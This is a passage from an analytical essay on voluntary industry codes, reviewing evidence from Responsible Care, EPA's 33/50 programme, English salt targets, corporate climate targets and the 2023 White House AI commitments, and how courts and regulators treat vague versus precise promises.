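### Less damage from other companies' accidents

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied whether Responsible Care protected chemical companies from the consequences of one another's accidents. They selected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident.

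Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same branch by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then became negligible after the programme began. Barnett and King checked whether investors had become less worried as Bhopal receded into the past, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The losses shrank mainly for accidents at members' plants, and non-members benefited as much as members did.

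Barnett and King think better communication was responsible. The programme's first code required companies to talk to local communities about the risks of their plants, members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. But Barnett and King did not measure how much individual companies communicated, and share prices reflect what investors expected, not how companies ran their plants. Investors may have expected less public anger or fewer new regulations after an accident. They would also have had good reason to worry less if members' plants had become safer.

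A less favourable reading is that the programme reassured people while members polluted as much as before. Either way, the finding may help explain why the industry kept a programme that did not reduce its pollution, since companies got something they valued from it without having to cut emissions.

### Why safety might improve when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents was cheaper for companies than reducing pollution and benefited them more. An accident raises a company's insurance and liability costs. Barnett and King estimate that an average accident also reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and by another 2.6% if a worker died. By contrast, a company might save nothing by releasing less of several chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory, because the law did not restrict them.

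A company can prevent some accidents by changing how it organises work. Responsible Care's safety self-audits, signed reports and peer pressure could draw senior managers' attention to problems they had overlooked, and workers have an obvious interest in carrying out safety measures. Reducing pollution often costs more because it requires a company to redesign its production process or install treatment equipment, and signed reports do not provide the money for either.

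This fits the earlier ten-firm example, in which a company keeps an unenforced promise if its own benefit covers the cost. It also suggests that Responsible Care depended on the surrounding law, which made accidents expensive for companies but let them emit some pollution without paying for it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore recommend using self-regulation to complement regulation.

The explanation is plausible, but the difference may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Serious accidents are rare, so any effect on them is hard to estimate, and the two studies used different instruments. Two research teams have produced evidence for the pollution findings, but only one found fewer accidents, and that result disappears in later data.

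### Outside certification after 2005

King and Lenox suggested that a code might need sanctions from "informed outsiders", a role the federal regulator played for the nuclear power industry. The chemical association adopted part of this idea in 2002, when it approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

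By then much of the programme was no longer distinctive, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Companies had begun to distance themselves from Responsible Care, and the association hoped that certification would restore its credibility.

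The reform allowed researchers to test the effect of adding verification to an existing code by comparing members' progress before and after 2005 with that of non-members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Both results held after accounting for companies' self-selection into the programme. The studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, but neither supports the hope that outside auditors would transform the programme.

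The most likely reason for the disappointing result on pollution is that the reform added audits without setting a limit on how much pollution a plant could release. To gain a certificate, a company had to show that it had a management system for setting environmental goals, working towards them and reviewing its progress. A company with modest goals and good procedures could presumably pass, and the audit would give it little reason to choose more ambitious goals.

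Li and colleagues (2014) suggest that certification had little left to correct on accidents because companies already had their own reasons to follow the safety requirements, and auditors added no further pressure. The growth of regulation may also have limited the effect of certification on both outcomes. Where the law already required most of what the code contained, members and non-members had to do much the same things, and certification could affect only the rest.

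The timing of the reform may also have made its effect harder to see. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues treated every member plant as certified from 2005, but companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, so some plants counted as certified had probably not yet been audited. Others may have started preparing as early as 2002, when the association announced the change, and any improvements they made then would count in their record before certification.

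## Have voluntary programmes worked better in other industries?

Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005 but still set no limit on pollution. A US government programme in the 1990s set numerical goals and deadlines but had no auditors. Researchers have also studied salt reduction by English food companies, corporate climate targets, and employers' ethics codes for their staff. Each case met only some of the eight conditions for a checkable promise, so comparing them gives some idea of which conditions matter.

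### Numerical goals for toxic chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in early 1991 to reduce releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to cut these by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured against 1988. These goals were national, and EPA's *The 33/50 Program* explains that the agency asked companies to set their own. Companies that joined had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and more than 82% named a specific target, as Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*.

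In July 1991, EPA (1991) announced that more than 200 companies had promised cuts averaging 50% by 1995. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294, about one in eight, accepted, but they accounted for 58.8% of releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990.

Companies could refuse to join, drop out or miss their targets without penalty. EPA offered those that joined certificates, a mention in its annual reports and a chance to share information on cleaner methods. The publicity was modest, and Innes and Sam note that even a researcher needed some effort to find out who had joined. However, the law already required plants to report their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the database that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. Plants supplied their own figures, but a company that fell behind on its targets could not legally stop reporting.

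By EPA's account, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. The 1988 baseline made the programme look more effective than it was, because releases were already falling before it began. In GAO's *Toxic Substances*, auditors working for the US Congress calculated that 40% of the reductions reported by 1994 had taken place before the programme existed, so at most 60% could be due to it. Companies outside the programme had reported 26% of the reductions, and the auditors had difficulty determining whether the reductions were valid and permanent.

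### Did the programme cause the reductions?

Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%, while other companies cut theirs by 42.9%. Economists have disagreed for years about whether the programme caused this difference.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and corrected for self-selection. They found that participation led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases, which Innes and Sam put at less than 19%. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-term profitability. The lower current return suggests that participants did some costly work beyond signing up.

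In 2007, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) argued that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes that affect every firm in a given year. For example, new rules or cheaper equipment might have led the whole industry to cut releases in 1992. A model that ignores such changes could overstate the programme's effect by including reductions that would have happened anyway.

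Innes and Sam allowed for such yearly changes in a sample of 319 manufacturing firms between 1989 and 1995, and still estimated that participation had cut releases by more than 45% of the participants' average level in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of this reduction came in 1992, soon after the companies joined. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, or some may have joined when they already had projects under way.

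Innes and Sam found that companies that later joined the programme had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% at other firms. These figures do not support critics' suspicion that companies joined because earlier reductions had already brought them close to the programme's goals. The slower start may have left participants with more cheap reductions still to make.

EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so most plants owned by participating companies had made no commitment. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 plants that had made a commitment with 1,908 that had not, all owned by participating companies. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46.3% at the plants with a commitment and by 42.8% at the others. After accounting for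 other influences on emissions, they found no statistically significant effect of a plant's commitment. They report that Gamper-Rabindran reached a consistent result in 2006, although she had to assume that every plant of a participating company took part.

The comparison between plants included only companies that had signed, so it could miss an effect of the company's pledge. A company could keep its promise by cutting releases wherever this was cheapest, including at plants that had made no commitment. Both groups of plants would then improve, and the comparison might show no difference between them. The result is good evidence that a plant's own pledge added little, but weaker evidence about the company's pledge. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) reports that releases fell significantly faster among participants than non-participants, though the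 effect was weaker with company-level participation data.

Estimates of how much the programme reduced releases therefore range from zero to nearly half. That is still a better record than Responsible Care's pollution code, for which no study found an average reduction.

### An unofficial reward for joining

EPA told companies that participants would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention", but Innes and Sam estimated that participation had reduced a plant's inspections by 26% to 37% by 1995, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%.

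Companies seem to have expected something like this. In the two years before the programme, 42% of future participants had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act, compared with 10% of other firms. Participants were also much larger, which explains part of the gap. But after controlling for size and other differences, Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

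Lighter inspection is a private benefit of membership, like the access to customers in the ten-firm example. Innes and Sam's estimates suggest that inspectors mostly rewarded companies for joining rather than for cutting pollution, since lower releases reduced inspections by only a further 6.4%. Inspectors who visit participants less often may also miss breaches of other rules.

The agency that invited companies to join 33/50 could also inspect and penalise them, and it apparently treated those that joined more gently. If Innes and Sam are right about this gentler treatment, the programme was not a pure test of promises without incentives.

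### Salt reduction in England

The Food Standards Agency, a government body, began a campaign in the early 2000s to reduce salt in processed food. In 2006 it published voluntary limits for more than 80 categories of food, to be met by 2010, and it later set stricter limits for 2012. Because the limits applied to types of food, a bread manufacturer knew its competitors faced the same request. The agency monitored companies' progress, and government surveys measured how much salt people were eating.

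In 2011 the government introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Salt targets continued under the deal, and the main change was that the food industry gained more freedom to set targets and monitor its own progress.

*Quantifying the Impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on Salt Intake, Cardiovascular Disease and Gastric Cancer Burdens* (Laverty et al., 2019) compared the trends before and after the change, using surveys in which people collected their urine for 24 hours. Most of the salt people eat leaves the body in urine, so the measurement does not depend on companies' reports or on people's memory of their meals.

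| | Yearly fall in daily salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall after the deal began in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

Salt intake kept falling, but only a little over half as fast as before. Laverty and colleagues used a simulation of the English population to estimate that the slowdown had led to about 9,900 additional cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of gastric cancer by 2018. Their estimate assumes that the earlier rate of decline would otherwise have continued.

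Researchers call this design an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the years before a policy changes, extend it into later years and treat any departure from it as the effect of the change. Like a fixed-effects model, this avoids comparing groups that differed from the start. But anything else that changed at about the same time can look like an effect of the policy.

The slowdown could have had other causes, which is a serious problem for the study. Companies may have already removed the salt that was easiest to remove, in which case progress would have slowed under any policy. The recession may also have changed what people bought. The surveys were several years apart, so the trend after 2011 rests on few measurements. The study also had no comparison with a similar country that had kept the earlier system.

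Evidence about the pledges themselves makes that explanation more plausible. Knai and colleagues (2015), in *Has a Public–Private Partnership Resulted in Action on Healthier Diets in England?*, examined what companies said they were doing under the deal's food pledges. They judged that 37% of the measures were clearly already under way, and another 37% possibly so. Companies can keep a pledge without changing anything if it covers what they already do. The companies' progress reports were also too thin and inconsistent to establish how fully they had carried out their pledges.

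The salt programme is the only one of these cases in which researchers directly measured people's exposure to the harm. Salt intake did fall before 2011, but the argument that the agency's targets and monitoring caused the fall depends on the timing.

### What happened to climate targets for 2020?

Unlike Responsible Care, corporate climate targets usually include a numerical goal and a deadline. In 2025, 84% of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target, compared with 34% of companies in the broader Russell 3000, according to *Emission Impossible* (2026), a report by Andrew Jones of the Conference Board, a business research organisation.

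Many current emissions targets run to 2030 or 2050, but a large group of older ones expired in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced the results for 1,041 companies that had reported such targets to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

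| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Dropped it without reporting the outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

Finland's national airline, Finnair, belongs to the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 came. Finnair had replaced it with two later goals, to cut emissions by about half by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

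Companies do not always drop a target to hide a failure. Some replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year, and on average the companies that dropped their targets cut emissions about as much as those that met them, though they had more often been behind schedule. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check the dropped targets that had promised a cut in total emissions, and found that 63.2% would have been missed. If the same were true of all 320 companies that dropped their targets, the number of missed targets would rise from 88 to about 290, or 28% of the sample.

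The Covid-19 pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the dropped targets disappeared in 2020. More targets may have been dropped than Jiang and colleagues counted, because they left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP.

The 60.8% compliance rate is based on companies' own reports. We cannot tell from it whether the targets reduced emissions, because the sample included no companies without targets for comparison. Some companies may have promised only what they already expected to achieve. The targets companies missed were no more ambitious than the ones they met, so excessive ambition does not explain the failures.

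### Little cost for missing a target

The 88 companies that missed their targets seldom publicised the failure. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 acknowledged it. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted failing. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the dropped targets.

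Jiang and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices in the days around the publication of the results. Companies that missed their targets saw no significant increase in environmental shareholder proposals and no significant decline in the tone of their press coverage or in their environmental ratings. However, one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

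Yet when companies announced these targets, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose, although their share prices did not respond significantly. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose almost nothing when it came due. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and suggest that these companies may have noticed that nobody was checking.

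Two cases give a hint of what more publicity might do. Kraft Heinz and FedEx both admitted missing their targets, and the failures made news headlines. Relative to their expected returns, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% in the days around the articles. Both companies received shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. If the reaction was real, investors penalised these companies for admitting they had missed their targets, while companies that said nothing avoided the penalty.

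Outside attention may still help. Companies that received more press coverage on greenhouse gases were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. But in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon, fewer companies met their targets and more dropped them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure may make companies readier to abandon a target than to miss it publicly, or that the successes companies report elsewhere may be less reliable.

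### Ethics codes for employees

The promises discussed so far were made by companies that nobody can easily punish for breaking them. A company that writes an ethics code for its employees, however, can dismiss those who break it. It can also pay for training, set up a confidential channel for complaints and consider conduct when deciding promotions.

Studies of whether corporate ethics codes work have given mixed results. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009), a meta-analysis, combined their results to estimate average effects on what people judged to be right, what they intended to do, and how they or their companies behaved. Codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decision-making and behaviour, as did supporting measures such as enforcement and backing from top management.

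This is the most favourable general finding on codes, but it may overstate their benefits. Effects on judgements and intentions may be larger than effects on conduct, because a manager who tells a researcher that bribery is wrong may still pay a bribe. Companies that adopt and enforce codes may also have been more careful about the law beforehand. Averaging many studies makes the result more precise but cannot remove a bias they share.

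Schell-Busey recommends that regulation rely mainly on persuasion, with sanctions in reserve if persuasion fails. Responsible Care used persuasion without a credible threat of sanctions, whereas an employer can credibly threaten to discipline staff.

That threat is weaker at the top of the company. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors, who were responsible for enforcing its ethics code, waived parts of the code so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company. In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US public companies to disclose whether they had an ethics code and whether they had waived it for senior managers. This let outsiders see exceptions to the code, which is part of what a rule for changing a promise should do.

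The quality of a code may matter as well as its existence. Erwin (2011) found that companies with high-quality codes appeared significantly more often among the top performers in public rankings of corporate citizenship, sustainability and ethical behaviour. Better codes may improve conduct, but it could also be that well-run companies write better codes. Rankings are also an uncertain measure of conduct. Jiang and colleagues found that environmental ratings rose when companies announced climate targets but did not fall significantly when the companies missed them, so rankings may partly reflect what companies publish rather than what they do.

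### Which conditions recur?

The table sets the four cases against the eight conditions, with separate columns for the two periods of the English salt programme.

| Condition | 33/50 | Salt before 2011 | Salt under the Responsibility Deal | 2020 climate targets | Employee ethics codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable goal | Yes, nationally and for most participants | Yes, by type of food | Yes for salt | Yes | Varies |
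| Deadline | 1992 and 1995 | 2010, then 2012 | Yes for salt | 2020 | Standing rules, so no end date |
| Named owner | No general requirement | The agency led the programme | Each company for its own pledges | Not studied | Managers or ethics committees in some companies |
| Public reporting | Required by law | Government monitoring | Companies' own reports, of uneven quality | Voluntary, and often stopped | Mostly internal |
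| Outside verification | Limited, as plants supplied the figures | Surveys of the population's salt intake | Same surveys, but little checking of companies | Not required | The employer checks its staff |
| Consequence for breach | None officially | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | Almost none observed | Discipline |
| Rule for changing the promise | None, and companies could leave | The agency revised the limits | Industry had more say | None | US public companies must disclose waivers for senior managers |
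| Coverage of competitors | One in eight invited companies, but 59% of releases | Limits addressed to the whole industry | Companies that signed | Each company acted alone | Each company acts alone |

The best evidence of an effect on public harms comes from 33/50 and the salt programme before 2011. Both had a numerical goal, a deadline and a data source that companies could not switch off when the results were bad, and both covered a large part of the problem. Neither had a formal penalty for breaking a promise.

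The climate targets had numbers and dates too, but companies controlled the reporting, and almost a third of them let their targets disappear. A precise promise seems to need a record that lasts even if the company loses interest in the promise. Employee codes seem to work better when they are enforced and senior management supports them, but this may not apply to a company's own promises, since the company has no employer to hold it to them.

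This pattern rests on very few cases. Economists still dispute whether 33/50 had any effect, and the salt study had no comparison group. Government agencies ran both programmes, so companies may have responded to the possibility of regulation or, in the case of 33/50, to the prospect of fewer inspections. It is therefore unclear how much of any effect came from the targets and public data and how much from the agency's involvement.

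## Why are codes worded so broadly, and can a court or regulator enforce them anyway?

The 33/50 programme and the early English salt limits specified amounts and deadlines, but most codes specify neither. Companies sometimes word codes broadly to evade responsibility, but they also have legitimate reasons to do so.

### Five causes of broad wording

Every company that signs a joint code must agree to its wording. Suppose five companies are willing to cut their emissions by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The highest target all five will accept is 10%, which is less than four of them were willing to do. A phrase such as "ongoing reduction" lets them avoid agreeing on a figure, because each company can sign it with its own number in mind.

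Companies in different businesses may also have to sign the same text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. The signatories ranged from OpenAI, which trains some of the most capable models, to companies that mostly do not develop their own. All promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, although only eight made models that produce either. Fourteen companies received the full score on that promise, many because they made no such models.

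The scope of the commitments had to change for the same reason. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders would have promised almost nothing. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House redefined the scope as models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it has since differed from company to company.

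Codes are also worded broadly because drafters are uncertain how the technology will develop. The July text listed frontier models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but a list like this goes out of date with the next release. If the text had also required a particular test for dangerous capabilities, companies might later have had to choose between running an obsolete test and breaking their promise.

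Competition law discourages rivals from agreeing on exact terms. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on details of their diesel exhaust-cleaning systems, including the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The three had avoided competing to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Their agreement held environmental performance down, and a code that raises it is easier to defend. But a lawyer would still hesitate over a joint promise by AI companies to release no new model before a certain date, because it restricts what competitors sell. A promise to test models before release, with each company testing in its own way, is legally much safer.

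Lawyers also want to protect their client from lawsuits. They can replace "will" with "aims to", add "generally" or "as appropriate", and turn a duty to inspect into a right to inspect.

Bargaining and competition law can explain broad wording only in joint codes, since a company writing its own code has no co-signatories to satisfy and makes no agreement with rivals. Yet individual companies wrote almost half of the codes in the OECD survey, and few of the survey's environmental codes had measurable objectives. Companies can be precise on their own when people expect a number from them, as more than a thousand were when they set climate targets for 2020. This suggests that companies often choose vague wording for their own codes, though it is unclear whether they do so because they are unsure what they can achieve or because they want to avoid blame.

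### The case for breadth

Broad wording can bring in companies that a strict text would keep out. Where free riding is the main problem, a modest promise by the whole industry may achieve more than a demanding one by its two cleanest members. A broad code also gives signatories a reason to keep meeting, and they may later agree on something stricter. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required very little of governments, but within two years they had agreed the Montreal Protocol, which set dates and quantities for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. New evidence of damage over Antarctica helped speed up the talks. By contrast, the 2002 revision of Responsible Care still set no limits on pollution.

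Broad wording also leaves room to learn. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and apply one approach across countries with different laws. If nobody yet knows the best way to test a model, a rule that requires one method could do harm.

However, companies learn little from one another's experiments unless they publish the results. The argument supports leaving the method open, but a company can do that and still promise to publish, by a certain date, what it did and found.

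### What high compliance may mean

Broad promises are easy to keep, and a high rate of compliance can look like success. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) challenged this reading. It responded to international law scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though sanctions are rare. These scholars concluded that enforcement mattered little and that most breaches came from unclear wording or a lack of means to comply.

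Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Parties usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. States that cannot or will not provide that enforcement tend to settle for a shallow agreement and comply with it.

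In the earlier example of ten firms, keeping the code cost each firm 10 and brought it 3 in reputation, so breaking it saved 7. Suppose the industry can make the code less demanding, and costs and benefits shrink in proportion. A code half as demanding costs 5 and brings in 1.5, so breaking it saves 3.5. If the only penalty is embarrassment worth 2, firms will keep a code that asks for up to two-sevenths (about 29%) of the original effort and break anything stricter. An industry that knows this will write the weaker code. All ten firms will then comply, but each will gain about 5.7 instead of the 20 from the full code.

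The pledges in England's Responsibility Deal partly fit this description, since many of the measures that companies reported were already under way. The law firm Slaughter and May made a similar point about the White House commitments when they appeared. The companies promised to test their models before release, which they would have done anyway, and the text did not say what the tests would involve or who would run them. All 16 companies also met the commitment to report what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and a company that wants to sell a model does have good reason to describe its abilities.

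High compliance doesn't prove that a code is shallow, because a demanding code with good enforcement would also have high compliance. The Downs argument also isn't a reason to prefer a code that everyone breaks.

### A clause that nobody could be shown to have broken

The seventh White House commitment includes the words "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". These teams deal with abuse and harmful uses of a company's products. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to find a fact that is inconsistent with the clause, and it is hard to think of one.

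A company that halves its safety team can say that the smaller team has more authority. If it takes away the team's power to delay a launch, it can point to a larger budget. If it disbands the team and moves the staff into product groups, it can claim that safety is now part of every product. A company without a safety team has not clearly promised to create one, and the word "generally" also allows exceptions.

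Wang and colleagues wrote their own test because they needed something they could score. A company passed if it publicly identified a trust and safety team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

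The other 14 companies may still have kept the commitment. Wang and colleagues looked only at what companies had published, and a company could have a powerful team without describing it. Any of them could also say it never agreed to this test. Across all the commitments, two researchers scoring separately agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, and unclear wording was one of the main reasons they differed on the rest.

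The promise of "protecting children", in the same sentence of the commitments, was similarly hard to score. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. A stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point on the same facts.

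They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A version of the clause on trust and safety teams that follows this advice might read:

> By 1 July 2027, the company will publish the name of the executive who heads its trust and safety team. After that date, it will not release a new flagship model until this executive has approved the release in writing. The chief executive may overrule a refusal but must publish the decision within 30 days. Each January, an outside auditor with access to the release records will publish the number of approvals, refusals and overruled refusals in the previous year.

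The clause requires every flagship release to have either written approval or a published decision to overrule. A single release with neither would prove a breach, as would a missing name on 2 July or a missing audit report at the end of January. The clause lets the team decide how to assess a model, so it keeps most of the flexibility that defenders of broad wording want.

The new version has weaknesses too. A company could appoint an executive who approves everything, or call its riskiest product something other than a flagship model. The clause also covers only the team's power over releases, not its daily work against fraud and abuse. Precise wording often covers less than the vague phrase it replaces seemed to, and a company can comply with it without reducing any harm. But outsiders would at least know whether the company had done what it said.

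### False statements to consumers

When a company tells customers it follows a voluntary code, laws against deception apply to that statement even if the code itself is not binding.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

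The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of making information public after telling users they could keep it private. Facebook settled and accepted an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC later accused it of breaking the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually cannot obtain a fine for a first deception under section 5. Its power therefore depends largely on these orders, which make a company's voluntary statements nearly binding.

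State consumer laws can have a similar effect. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with letters and press releases that said the workers were treated well. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it for false advertising. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that false advertising law could apply to such statements. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

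Deception law is harder to apply to AI safety promises than to privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Many people choose a social network partly for its privacy settings, but someone choosing a chatbot may not care whether the developer tested if it could help people make biological weapons. The promise would also have to be specific enough to be false, and a promise of "empowering" a team is too vague.

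A company's account of what it has already done is easier to verify. If a company wrote that it had carried out a particular test on a particular model, a regulator could check the records, but a claim to be "working towards" a commitment is much harder to disprove. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, describes how it is "meeting and working towards" them.

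### Investors and codes of ethics

Shareholders can sue a company under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act if they lose money because of a false or misleading statement. They must show, among other things, that a reasonable investor would have considered the statement important and that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Claims based on codes of ethics often fail because judges do not regard general statements about values as facts.

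In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued because the company's chief executive had broken the code of ethics whose high standards he and the company had publicly promoted. The federal appeals court in California found the statements about the code "transparently aspirational" and not objectively false, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The shareholders argued that the company should have disclosed his conduct, but the law firm Benesch says the judges rejected this because Hewlett-Packard had never suggested that nobody would break the code. The judges also worried that a ruling for the shareholders could turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud.

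The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a case against a health insurer that had committed significant regulatory violations. Judge José Cabranes wrote that "banal and vague" statements about the importance of compliance "do not invite reasonable reliance" (Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*). According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019), the court called the statements in Cigna's code "textbook" examples of puffery, the legal term for praise too general to rely on.

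The same court had reached a different result in *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014). Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring staff, but not about serious pollution problems at one of its plants. The judges allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed because the description was specific enough to reassure an investor. Cigna, by contrast, had accompanied its statements with remarks about the many complicated rules it faced, which the court took as a sign of caution. The law firm Dorsey (2019) concluded that the court had "effectively offered companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies".

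General wording does not always protect a company. In a New York case, a company's code said it made employment decisions solely on merit, was committed to a workplace free of harassment and disciplined employees for misconduct. After the Cigna ruling, the company argued that such statements were too general to support a claim, but the law firm A&O Shearman reports that the court refused to end the case. Saying that a company disciplines offenders is closer to a factual claim than saying it values integrity, particularly if shareholders allege that managers were among the offenders.

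Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, lawyers who reviewed the decisions after Cigna, found that some courts had allowed claims even over wording that judges normally dismiss as puffery. They cite the jewellery retailer Signet, which settled with its shareholders for $240 million. The shareholders had also accused Signet of misleading them about its customer loans, so it is unclear how much the statements in the code alone would have cost.

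### Workers under a supplier code

The people a code is supposed to protect may have no legal claim when it is broken. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart sued the company. Its contracts with the factories included a code on pay, working hours, forced labour and other conditions. The workers alleged that their employers broke the code and that Wal-Mart failed to monitor compliance properly. According to their complaint, only 8% of Wal-Mart's audits in 2004 were unannounced, and factories often coached workers on what to tell the auditors.

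The workers argued, among other things, that Wal-Mart had promised their employers to monitor the factories and that the promise was meant to benefit the workers. In American law, someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce a promise made for their benefit. The federal appeals court in California rejected the argument because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised to do so. The code's duties fell on the factories, so the workers had no promise by Wal-Mart to enforce.

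Wal-Mart's contract stated precisely what suppliers had to do and let Wal-Mart punish them, leaving open only what Wal-Mart itself had to do. The clothing codes in the OECD survey that allowed a company to end a supplier's contract were similarly one-sided.

### Firm and verifiable commitments in EU law

Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats breaking a commitment in a code of conduct as misleading if the company has undertaken to be bound by the code and has indicated this in its dealings with consumers. The commitment must also be firm rather than "aspirational" and "capable of being verified", and the breach must be likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

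These conditions exclude the White House clause on trust and safety teams, because nobody can verify whether a company has kept it. The rewritten version would probably be firm and verifiable enough, but a European authority would still have to show that the company had told consumers it was bound by the clause and that this claim was likely to influence them.

The directive also prohibits a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code. European law is therefore strictest about claims of adoption, which are easy to check, and makes compliance enforceable only where the code's wording is firm.

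### Why precision carries a legal risk

American and European law treat codes differently, but under both, a company takes on more legal risk when its promise is precise. If it promises written approval for every release, a single missing signature can make that statement false, while a promise to empower its staff carries almost no such risk.

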